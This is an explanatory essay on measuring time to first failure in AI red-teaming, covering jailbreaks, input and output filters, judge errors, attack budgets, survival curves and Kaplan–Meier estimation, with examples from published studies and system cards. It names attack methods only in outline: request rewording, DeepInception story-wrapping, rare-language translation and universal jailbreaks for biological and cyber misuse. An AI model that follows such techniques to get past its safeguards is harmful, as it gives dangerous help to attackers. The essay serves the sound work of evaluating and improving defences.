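# Time-to-first-failure measures in AI red-teaming and the bias from conditioning on what happens after treatment

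## Red-team tests and randomised comparison

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out what harmful behaviour an attacker could draw from it. The attackers may be security professionals, paid crowdworkers or other AI models. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 such exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

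Red-teamers commonly summarise a test in one number, which may be the share of attacks that succeeded or the number of attempts, turns or hours up to the first success. Suppose a model lasts forty attempts with a new filter and ten without it. Whether we can conclude that the filter helped depends on which attacks were counted in each figure.

### Jailbreaks, safeguards and judges

In most red-team tests of language models, testers look for jailbreaks. They start from a request the model should refuse, such as one for help building a phishing website, and change the wording or the setting until the model complies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the original request the base harmful prompt and describe a jailbreak as a transformation of that prompt or of the system's settings. They count sending the prompt unaltered as the simplest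 case.

A safeguard is any protection that an attacker has to get past. In safety fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples and feedback that favour declining harmful requests. Filters leave the model unchanged. An input filter is a separate classifier that checks the user's message and can block it before the model answers, while an output filter checks the answer and can block that. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a red-teaming programme that tested classifier defences and received 113 reports of jailbreaks. Developers often combine several protections, so researchers have to specify which they are testing. Comparing a fine-tuned model with and without an output filter is a different test from comparing a model that has both protections with one that has neither.

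A judge, which may be a person or a program, then decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found four kinds of judge: lists of refusal phrases (a reply containing none of them counts as a success), trained safety classifiers, language models with a grading prompt, and human annotators. Twenty-three of the papers did not define harm.

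The measured attack success rate depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies from one attack on two models. A human annotator counted 4.2% of one model's replies and 5.0% of the other's as successes, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker, though the difference between the models remained statistically significant for only one of them after correction for multiple testing. The human labels came from a single person, so they are a useful reference but may contain errors.

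Some teams add further checks before counting a jailbreak as successful. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) gave each tester at most thirty minutes and counted a jailbreak only after the tester, a second human and a model classifier had all accepted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used a scoring rubric for each harmful query and required at least half the score that a model without safeguards achieved.

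### What a success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the share of targets broken within a stated budget. A target is the unit exposed to attack, such as one harmful prompt put to one version of a model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts goals that attackers reached, not individual attacks that worked. A target broken only once in several hundred tries still counts as a full success.

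The number of tries allowed can therefore affect the success rate more than anything else does. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods. One method drew 392 responses for each prompt and had a success rate of 0.89, while the other drew one response for each prompt and had a success rate of 0.31.

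*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) examines how much a result of this kind can establish. It asks how far a clean sheet (a test in which no attack succeeds) should change the odds that a model's risk is elevated rather than acceptable. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability q₁ if the risk is elevated and q₀ if it is acceptable. Then n independent failed attacks multiply the odds of elevated risk by ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ. With 520 prompts and success rates of 1% and 0.5%, the factor is about 0.07, so a clean sheet is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. If both rates are ten times smaller, the factor is 0.77, and a clean sheet is very weak evidence.

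The same formula explains why a high success rate doesn't by itself make a good test. Take an attack campaign that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. When it fails, the odds of danger fall ninefold. If the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, five failures in a row cut the odds by less than a factor of eight. (These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, and Kaur concedes that q₀ would be hard to estimate in practice.)

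The paper's most useful point for comparing safeguards is that a tester who sends a hundred messages, shaping each one by the last reply, has run only one trial. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. Kaur's calculation scores the whole campaign by whether it succeeded, so it ignores the order and number of messages. Time-to-first-failure measures do take these into account, but they treat messages as elapsed time rather than as separate trials.

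### Time to first failure

Let T be the number of attempts up to and including the first successful attack, and let K be the budget, the largest number of attempts the test allows. Both can also be measured in turns or hours. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used this setup in *Helpful to a Fault* to test AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They tried up to ten attack plans on each harmful prompt and stopped at the first that worked. They set T to the index of that plan, or to infinity if all ten failed.

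When a target is not broken, the analyst knows only that T exceeds K, which is called censoring. This is common with recent models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only as "more than" some amount, because testing found no technique that worked on either model more than 75% of the time in any misuse domain.

Two functions of the attempt number k describe how a set of targets gives way:

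- The survival curve S(k) is the probability that a target is still unbroken after k attempts, that is, the probability that T > k.
- The hazard h(k) is the probability that a target breaks at attempt k, given that it was unbroken until then.

Here are ten invented targets, A to J, with a budget of eight attempts each.

| Attempt k | Unbroken before attempt k | Broken at attempt k | h(k) | S(k) |
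|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | A, B | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| 2 | 8 | C | 1/8 | 7/10 |
| 3 | 7 | D, E | 2/7 | 5/10 |
| 4 | 5 | none | 0 | 5/10 |
| 5 | 5 | F | 1/5 | 4/10 |
| 6 | 4 | G | 1/4 | 3/10 |
| 7 | 3 | none | 0 | 3/10 |
| 8 | 3 | H | 1/3 | 2/10 |

Targets I and J survive all eight attempts. The attack success rate is 1 − S(K), where K is the budget, so it is 80% with a budget of eight attempts and would have been 50% with a budget of three. The survival curve is calculated as a fraction of all ten targets, whereas the hazard is calculated as a fraction of the targets not yet broken. When H breaks at attempt eight, the survival curve falls by 10 percentage points, but the hazard is one third because only H, I and J were left.

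The two columns carry the same information. To be unbroken after three attempts, a target has to get through attempt one, then get through attempt two having survived attempt one, then get through attempt three having survived both. The chance of getting through attempt j, for a target that has reached it, is 1 − h(j). Multiplying these chances gives

S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k)).

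For k = 3, the table gives 8/10 × 7/8 × 5/7 = 5/10, because each numerator cancels with the next denominator. The 98% figure above is the special case in which the hazard is 1% at every attempt. S(392) is then 0.99^392, or about 0.02, which leaves about a 98% chance of at least one failure in 392 attempts.

### What random assignment guarantees

If the ten targets in the table faced a model without the safeguard, measuring the safeguard's effect requires knowing how long the same targets would have lasted with it. Each target therefore has two possible times to first failure, T(1) with the safeguard and T(0) without it, which statisticians call potential outcomes. Target C has T(0) = 2. If its T(1) is 7, the safeguard delays the first failure on that target by five attempts.

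A patient in a medical trial gets either the new treatment or the old one, so nobody sees both outcomes. Red-teamers can sometimes replay the same prompt against both versions of a model, but the replay doesn't exactly repeat the original event. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the model can first fail on different attempts in two runs of the same prompt, even if the system hasn't changed. A human tester who has already beaten one version also brings what worked to the next. In general, then, the comparison has to be between groups, and the natural one is between the survival curve that all the targets would have with the safeguard and the curve that they would all have without it.

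Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming with medical trials. In their hypothetical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. These percentages are estimates, while the estimand, the quantity the study sets out to estimate, concerns what would happen to the wider patient population under each treatment. Comparing safeguards tested under different budgets makes as little sense as comparing two-year survival in one arm with three-year survival in the other.

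A researcher can randomise prompts, conversations or testers in a red-team test. For an automated attack, it is simplest to randomly assign each prompt to the version with or without the safeguard. On a live service, the researcher can assign whole conversations. With human red-teamers, it may be better to assign each person to one arm, so that everything they do falls in that arm. Kaur's point about trials applies here too: forty messages from one tester, all against the same version, are not forty separate assignments.

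The coin flip makes the two arms alike, on average, in everything fixed before assignment. This includes traits the researcher has recorded, such as a prompt's topic, and traits nobody has thought to measure, such as a tester's stubbornness. It also includes the potential outcomes T(1) and T(0), which do not depend on the arm a target is assigned to. For example, a prompt that would break any version at the first attempt is equally likely to go to either arm. The observed survival curve in the safeguard arm therefore estimates the curve that all the targets would have had with the safeguard, and likewise for the arm without it. In a test with ten prompts per arm, one arm can still easily draw most of the hard ones by chance, and this becomes unlikely only with more prompts.

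Random assignment does not guarantee that the rest of the test is the same in both arms. If testers in one arm get different instructions, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the safeguard. Feffer and colleagues varied only the instructions, keeping the attacking model and the judge fixed, across 22,500 attacks on five models. Attack success rates were higher with instructions that contained examples of harm and lower with those that defined the harm explicitly.

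A judge can also err differently in the two arms, and randomising the prompts doesn't correct for this. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that attackers break half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. If the judge makes more false alarms than missed successes on one system, and the reverse on the other, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%.

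### Events that happen after assignment

A post-treatment event is anything that happens after the researcher assigns the safeguard and that the safeguard may influence. As a rough rule, anything the researcher could have recorded before randomising is not post-treatment, such as the topic of a prompt or a tester's experience at recruitment.

Attack success does not pass that check. Some targets would break within the budget without the safeguard but not with it, so the safeguard affects which attacks succeed. The average number of attempts per successful jailbreak is calculated only from those successful attacks.

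Reaching attempt six unbroken is also a post-treatment event. In the table, G, H, I and J do so, and C might join them with the safeguard in place, since its T(1) is 7. The denominator of the hazard at attempt six is exactly the group that reaches that attempt unbroken.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) observes that red-teamers whose accounts are constantly banned will spend less time looking for jailbreaks. When bans are part of the safeguard, the safeguard therefore affects which testers have given up by the second day.

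Events after treatment can enter an analysis through steps that look routine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted red-teaming queries only from users whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who had joined the programme for other reasons. The aim is sensible, but the refusal rate depends on the classifier as well as the user. Under a more permissive classifier, some of the same users could have sent the same queries and been excluded.

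Suppose a researcher randomises properly but then compares only the attacks that succeeded, only the targets that reached attempt six, or only the testers who stayed to the end. Each remaining case is still in the arm to which it was randomly assigned. Does the difference between the arms still measure the safeguard's effect?

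## What counts as time and what counts as failure

The time to first failure, T, needs a precise definition, and red-teamers use many different ones. They have to choose how to measure time, when to start the clock, what event counts as the failure, what unit is under attack, and when testing stops. Two tests that differ in any of these can give different times for equally strong safeguards.

### The clock

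Testers can measure time to first failure in attempts, conversation turns, attack strategies, generated replies, tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes), money, computing time, hours of expert work or calendar days. The choice of unit can change which of two safeguards looks stronger.

Suppose a tester attacks the same model under two protections. The first is an input filter that immediately blocks suspicious messages with a stock reply, so each attempt is a single message and takes 30 seconds. The service with the filter also suspends the tester's account for a day after every ten blocked messages. The second is fine-tuning without a filter. The fine-tuned model keeps responding, so the tester pursues each attempt for six turns, which takes six minutes. The tester first gets past the filter on attempt 40 and first breaks the fine-tuned model on attempt 20.

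| Clock | Filter | Fine-tuning | Lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 20 | Filter |
| Turns | 40 | 120 | Fine-tuning |
| Tester's working time | 20 minutes | 2 hours | Fine-tuning |
| Calendar time | 3 days | 2 hours | Filter |

All four rows are correct, and which one matters depends on what limits the attacker. For someone running a script overnight, the number of attempts and the price of each matter most. A skilled human attacker is limited by working hours. A developer who needs time to notice an attack and respond benefits most when the attack takes more calendar days.

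The safeguard in this example affects how long an attempt takes, so attempt length is a post-treatment variable. A researcher who assumed three minutes per attempt in both arms would convert 40 and 20 attempts into two hours and one hour, and would wrongly conclude that the tester needed more time with the filter. The tester therefore has to record attempts and working time separately. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't repair a mismatched comparison of success rates afterwards unless they logged the test in fine detail. The same is true of comparisons of times.

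Two automated attacks can draw the same number of replies but use very different amounts of computing. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that repeatedly rewords a request. It drew up to 25 replies from the target model for each request, but it also used that model to reword the request and check for refusals. A count of replies leaves out this extra computing.

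A developer can also count computing time directly. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on automated searches for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would take about 80 years on one chip or a month on a thousand. This figure is the total computing used for the search, not the time to first failure.

### The failure

Some testers stop timing at the first reply without a refusal phrase, some at the first harmful answer, and some only when an AI agent completes a harmful task. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, is an even more demanding event. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to provoking one toxic remark.

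The definition of failure can determine whether a target counts as broken at all. In one attack, Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into four languages that are rare in training data and sent them to three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a failure, 144 of the 150 request-model pairs failed within four replies. When a language model graded the replies for specific and convincing answers, only 4 failed. The researchers inspected 50 of the final replies from one model, and 31 had only translated the request back into English.

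The requests may not be harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be allowed in two. A model will probably answer the harmless prompts on the first attempt with or without the safeguard. T is then 1 in both arms, and these prompts dilute any difference the safeguard makes on the others.

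### The unit, the start and the stop

Suppose a tester has 20 harmful prompts, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding every time the tester sends it. If the unit is the prompt, the average time to first failure is 20 attempts. If the unit is the model, and any harmful answer counts as a failure, there is a 64% chance that the model fails on the tester's first pass through the list. Finding a universal jailbreak can take much longer than either, because it has to work on most of the list.

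For a similar reason, a figure in expert hours is hard to interpret without the number of experts. If ten experts work separately, each with the same constant chance of success per hour, the first success comes on average ten times sooner than with one expert, and the total expert hours stay about the same. But if each expert needs five hours to learn the system before having any chance of success, ten experts will use at least fifty expert hours, while one might need six.

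When the clock starts determines how much preparation goes uncounted. Chouldechova and colleagues report that, in a comparison of two jailbreaking methods, one drew 392 replies per prompt, while the other drew one reply per prompt after running 500 steps of optimisation on it. If the clock starts when the attacker submits the finished prompt, the second method gets credit for only one attempt. Human testers also arrive with attacks that they or others developed earlier, and a count of hours usually leaves that work out.

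A tester can end the test at the first recorded failure or continue to the full budget. Stopping early takes fewer attempts, but continuing lets a researcher rescore the replies later with a better judge and find the first real failure, which may come after the first recorded one.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a time to first failure for two leading AI systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. It counts time as expert working time, and failure as a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Experts needed 10 minutes to find one for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

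The figure of 40 comes from only these two systems, with one successful attack on each. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't name the systems or give the number of testers. It refers to the time taken by "an expert red-teamer", which suggests one person per test but doesn't confirm it. It describes the success threshold as "a high rate of model compliance" with requests that the model had been trained to refuse, but gives no percentage, and says the two attacks performed similarly. It also cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, since a compliant answer can be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

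Single times are very noisy. Suppose one expert attacked each system once, and the hazard stayed constant throughout each test. If the two systems were equally hard to break, one time would still be at least 42 times the other, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, in about 5% of such pairs of tests. With that observed ratio, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the average times would run from about 1.1 to about 1,600. On these assumptions, the result is some evidence that the second system was harder to break, but it barely narrows down how much harder. The calculation also doesn't account for the Institute having chosen this pair as an example of progress.

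The two times also didn't cover the same work. The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a publicly known attack, and broke the second by developing a new one. The 10 minutes leave out the time somebody else spent inventing the public attack. If that had taken five hours, the total effort behind the two jailbreaks would have differed by less than a factor of 1.5. Leaving that time out is reasonable, because real attackers can use public attacks too, but part of the 40-fold rise may reflect the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one.

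The cause of the rise is less certain. The UK AI Security Institute says progress of this kind followed additional layers of safeguards at several companies, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Davies also credits targeted investment by developers, and doubts that models became more robust simply by becoming more capable. His main evidence is a public attack competition in which scores on a capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). This is evidence against capability as the main driver of robustness in general, but the competition measured attack success rates over many kinds of request, not expert hours on biological misuse.

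Nobody assigned safeguards to these two systems at random, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one layer. The systems may also differ in their underlying model and developer. Davies says his team has devised more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved, so the second system may have faced better-equipped testers than the first. In that case the rise would understate the improvement.

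Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric", and his other figures show how much it depends on the target. On a single model, his team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold gap. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to attack and others about five hours. The 40-fold figure therefore does not measure how fast AI safeguards are improving in general. The Institute likewise says that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and categories of misuse one measures.

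### Figures from 2026

Developers now publish similar figures in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn conversations where the model acted as an agent.

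The drop from the earlier seven hours to these six doesn't show that safeguards stopped improving, because the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure is for a "high rate" of compliance in biological misuse, while this one is for success on all the supplied requests in cyber misuse. OpenAI also changed the safeguards after the six-hour result. The Institute couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem, so there is no expert-hour figure for the safeguards that OpenAI launched.

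The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch and developed some of them within hours. "Within hours" is too vague to compare with six hours, and it leaves out the jailbreaks that took longer.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Nobody can convert these rates into a time to first failure without knowing how the failures are spread across requests. If every request had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra on each try, about 99% of the requests would succeed at least once in 50 tries. If instead 8.5% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the figure after 50 tries would still be 8.5%.

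### Times measured under different budgets

A success rate measured with 392 replies per prompt estimates a different quantity from one measured with a single reply, and testing more prompts doesn't bring the two closer together. Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "conceptual coherence" for the requirement that two measurements estimate quantities worth comparing.

An experiment on two Llama 2 models showed the difference, using 100 prompts and 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The models answered every prompt 49 times under each setting. The share of replies that succeeded stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

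A two-prompt example shows how that can happen. If one prompt succeeds 40% of the time and the other never does, the average success rate per reply is 20%, but only one of the two can ever succeed, however many times the tester tries. If both prompts succeed 20% of the time, the average is the same, but each will almost certainly succeed at least once in 49 tries.

The same argument applies to times, because a test with a budget of K attempts shows nothing about T beyond K. Suppose two safeguards both have a hazard of 1% at every attempt, and a researcher records each unbroken target as having lasted the full budget. The average recorded time is about 39 attempts with a budget of 50 and about 87 with a budget of 200. A reader who saw only these averages might conclude that the safeguard tested with the larger budget was more than twice as strong, although the two are identical.

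Times have one advantage over success rates here. If the researcher with the budget of 200 attempts kept the time for every target, readers can calculate the share still unbroken after 50 attempts and compare it with the other test. They can't calculate that share from the success rate at 200 attempts alone.

Cutting the longer test short is fair only if the attacker would have made the same first 50 attempts under the smaller budget, and attackers often plan around their budget. Nguyen and colleagues compared the rewording attack with DeepInception, which wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story. In the original set-up, rewording ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and broke 64% of the targets, while DeepInception got one reply per request and broke 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks at most five replies, rewording fell to 16% and DeepInception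 rose to 66%.

Besides the change in budget, rewording went from five searches to one and so lost four of its five starting points. The paper acknowledges that the two effects can't be separated. The comparison used 50 requests to one small model, and the paper claims no statistical significance. Still, a reversal this large is a good reason to distrust rankings of attacks, or of safeguards against them, when the budgets differ.

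The baseline also needs the same number of tries. In the large comparison of jailbreaks mentioned above, 31% of the unmodified prompts succeeded on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with one reply each. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies per prompt at a high level of randomness, 83% succeeded without any jailbreak. The best jailbreak in the original comparison reached 88% with about 50 tries. The judges weren't identical, so the remaining five-point difference shouldn't be given much weight, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over the one-reply baseline may have come from the extra tries.

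### Judge errors accumulate

A judge that is rarely wrong about single replies can still often report a first failure that never happened. Suppose a target never produces a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, in 50 attempts and about 63% in 100. The tester would record many unbreakable targets as broken, and more of them as the budget grew.

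Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors on a success rate, and it applies equally to the hazard at a single attempt. If the true hazard is h, the judge catches a share TPR of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share FPR of other replies, then

recorded hazard = TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h).

Suppose a safeguard cuts the true hazard from 5% to 0.5% per attempt, so that the average time to first failure rises from 20 attempts to 200. A judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of other replies would record hazards of about 5.5% and 1.4%, which give average times of about 18 and 69 attempts. The tenfold improvement would look less than fourfold, even though the judge applies the same rule to both arms. Real successes are rare under a strong safeguard, so most of the successes the judge records are false alarms.

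Nguyen and colleagues give a real example of long testing with uncertain judging. They put 50 unmodified harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. With one reply per request, none of their three judges recorded a successful attack. With 100 replies per request, the refusal-phrase check recorded successful attacks on all 50 requests, a trained classifier on 40, and a language model with a grading prompt on 25. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%, or 21 requests. So the model did fail on many requests it had refused at first, but half or more of the failures recorded by the refusal-phrase check were probably false. Some of those replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

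A second check before the clock stops would remove many false alarms. If a second judge with the same 1% error rate has to confirm each success, and the two judges err independently, the chance of a false alarm within 50 attempts drops from 39% to about 0.5%. The second check would also miss more real successes, because two judges who each catch 90% of them will agree on only 81%. The same incoherent reply may well fool both judges, though, in which case their errors aren't independent and the second check helps much less.

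### Whether a success repeats

Even when the judge is right, the first success may have been due to chance. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a jailbreak prompt that an attack program had counted as successful but that worked in only five of ten repeats against the same model. They then measured how much of this instability came from judging.

One study ran four automated attacks on five open-weight models and compared two rules for counting a success. The usual rule requires only one harmful verdict, while the strict rule requires ten verdicts in a row to agree. The strict rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge tested, including a fall from 96% to 80% for one attack, but the order of the attacks stayed the same. When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge, the drop disappeared, and they concluded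 that the judge had caused all of it.

A judge without randomness can still make the same mistake every time, so this remedy doesn't replace a check against human labels. Monteuuis and colleagues didn't attack commercial systems with several layers of safeguards, so their results may not carry over to those systems. They also give the sample size as ten prompts in one place and a thousand in another. If ten is right, a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points.

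Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a search that stops at the first success will often stop on a prompt that worked by luck. Suppose a tester tries different prompts, each of which works 5% of the time. The first success will take about 20 attempts on average, and the prompt that produced it will still work only 5% of the time. That one success is enough for an attacker who needed a single answer, but an attacker who needed help with every step of a long project has gained very little, so for them 20 attempts is a misleading measure of how long the safeguard lasted.

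A researcher who cares about the second attacker can define failure as a prompt that succeeds again in, say, at least eight of ten fresh runs. A prompt that works half the time would pass that test only about 5% of the time. The repeat runs take additional attempts and hours, so the researcher also has to decide in advance whether to count them toward the time to failure.

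## Estimating time to failure when some attacks never succeed

Eight of the ten targets in the earlier table broke, at attempts 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 8. Targets I and J survived all eight attempts, so their times are censored, and a researcher who wants the average time to first failure, T, must decide how to handle them.

Leaving out the two unbroken targets gives 29/8, or about 3.6 attempts, which is the average for only the eight weakest targets. Recording the two as failures at attempt eight gives 45/10, or 4.5, which is also too low because neither had broken by then. If target I would have broken at attempt 20 and target J at attempt 100, the true average is 14.9. If J would never have broken, the average is infinite, but the data from the first eight attempts would be the same.

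In the earlier example with a hazard of 1% at every attempt, T averages 100. With a budget of 50 attempts, the estimated average is about 39 if unbroken targets are recorded as failures at attempt 50, and about 23 if they are dropped. Testing more targets makes both estimates more precise but doesn't bring them closer to 100.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

A researcher can still estimate the survival curve up to the budget. If every target has the same budget, the estimate at each point is the fraction of targets that have not yet failed. If budgets differ, the usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958.

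Suppose a researcher with less money attacks the same ten targets, first tossing a coin for each to decide whether it gets four attempts or eight. Targets B, D, F, H and J get four. B and D break before reaching that limit, but F, H and J are still unbroken when testing stops.

| Attempt k | Unbroken and still under test | Broken at attempt k | Share getting through | Estimated S(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
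| 1 | 10 | A, B | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | C | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 7 | D, E | 5/7 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | none | 5/5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | none | 2/2 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | G | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1 | none | 1/1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | none | 1/1 | 0.25 |

The last column multiplies the shares together, as before, but each share now covers only the targets still under test. If n(j) targets are under test at attempt j and d(j) of them break, the estimate is

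S(k) = (1 − d(1)/n(1)) × (1 − d(2)/n(2)) × … × (1 − d(k)/n(k)).

F, H and J count towards the first four rows, where the researcher knows what happened to them, and leave the calculation after that.

The estimated share of targets still unbroken after eight attempts is 25%, compared with 20% in the full test. If the researcher had discarded F, H and J, the estimate would have been 14% (one in seven). If the researcher had assumed that all three would remain unbroken through attempt eight, it would have been 40% (four in ten).

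After attempt four, only G and I remain under test, and they represent all five targets that were unbroken at that point. This works if the targets that leave are, on average, as hard to break as the ones that stay. The coin toss ensures that here. If the tester had instead stopped testing the targets that looked hardest to break, G and I would probably be weaker than the other three, and the estimated curve would fall too fast. Account bans and testers who quit can cause the same problem.

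When every target has the same budget, no unbroken target leaves early, so each numerator cancels the next denominator, as in the earlier table. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is then the share of targets still unbroken, and one minus its value at K is the attack success rate.

The whole curve is still more informative than its last point because it also gives the success rate at every smaller budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) plotted such curves for eight automated attacks, with budgets from 1 to 100 calls to the target model. One attack ranked eighth with a single call, third with five calls and sixth with a hundred. A reader who saw the success rates at only one of those budgets would not know that the ranking changes.

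### Medians and restricted means

The median time to failure is the first attempt at which the survival curve is at or below one half. In the full table, this is attempt three. Finding it requires knowing only that I and J lasted longer than three attempts.

If fewer than half the targets break within the budget, the survival curve never falls to one half, so it doesn't give a median. Talokar and colleagues, for example, allowed up to ten attack plans per prompt and broke GPT-5.1 on 44.3% of their English prompts. The median number of plans for GPT-5.1 is therefore more than ten, and it may be infinite. A median calculated from only the 44.3% that broke describes those prompts, not the full set.

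The restricted mean, M(K), avoids this difficulty. It is the average of the smaller of T and K, which is the number of attempts a tester makes on a target when testing stops at the first failure or at the budget. The tester makes a first attempt on every target, a second on the share still unbroken after one attempt, a third on the share unbroken after two, and so on. Adding up these shares gives

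M(K) = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(K − 1), where S(0) = 1.

For the full table, M(8) is 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 4.5. Recording I and J as failures at attempt eight also gave 4.5. That calculation correctly estimated M(8), but not the average of T.

With mixed budgets, the shortcut fails for M(8) as well. The average number of attempts made is then 3.6, because F, H and J contribute only four attempts each. Adding up the Kaplan–Meier curve from the second table gives 4.5. (The exact match with the full test is luck.)

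M(K) can be calculated no matter how many targets remain unbroken. But it depends on K, so an M(8) of 4.5 can't be compared with an M(50) of 20. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the curve, which lets readers calculate M for any smaller budget.

### Discovery curves for AI agents

Talokar and colleagues applied these ideas to an automated red-teaming system called STING. They took 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. Each behaviour comes in four variants, with more or less detail and with or without hints about which software tools to use, making 176 prompts. One model writes the attack plans, a second carries out each plan in conversation, and two judges check for refusals and for completed steps. Each prompt gets up to ten plans, and each plan can run for up to ten turns. A prompt counts as broken, and its test stops, when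 the target agent completes every step of a plan.

Time is measured in plans, so the curves don't show whether a break on the first plan took a few turns or all ten. The planning model writes its ten plans as a batch, so later plans don't build on the failure of earlier ones. This makes the curve easier to read at a smaller budget, because a test with only five plans would probably have found much the same thing as the first half of this one.

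The researchers plotted discovery curves, which show the share of prompts broken by each plan, or 1 − S(s) after s plans. Since every prompt had the same budget, these are success rates at successive budgets, even though the researchers computed them with the Kaplan–Meier formula. To reduce each curve to one number, they proposed the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery:

RMJD(K) = (1 − S(1)) + (1 − S(2)) + … + (1 − S(K)).

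This is a restricted mean in another form. The K ones add up to K. The survival terms S(1) to S(K) are the terms of M(K + 1) without S(0), which is 1, so they add up to M(K + 1) − 1. Subtracting gives

RMJD(K) = K + 1 − M(K + 1).

In the ten-target table, M(9) is 4.5 + 0.2 = 4.7, so RMJD(8) is 9 − 4.7 = 4.3. Adding the discovery shares directly also gives 4.3.

The extra 1 distinguishes a target that breaks at the last attempt from one that never breaks. A target that breaks at attempt s adds K + 1 − s to the total before averaging, so a break at the first attempt counts K, a break at the last counts 1, and an unbroken target counts 0. With the simpler quantity K − M(K), a break at the last attempt would also count 0.

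RMJD divided by K is therefore a success rate in which late successes count for less. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) similarly proposes a success rate with a discount for attack steps. Because of the discount, GPT-5.1's 44.3% success rate could correspond to an RMJD anywhere from 0.44, if every break came on the tenth plan, to 4.43, if every break came on the first.

Measured by RMJD, Qwen3-Next was the easiest of the five 2025 models to break, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was the same at different numbers of plans, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of budget here, unlike in *Fair ASR*. The AgentHarm score, which uses hand-written checks to grade how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, gave a similar order.

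| Model | Prompts broken within 10 plans | AgentHarm score, 5 plans | AgentHarm score, 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 28.0 | 32.3 |

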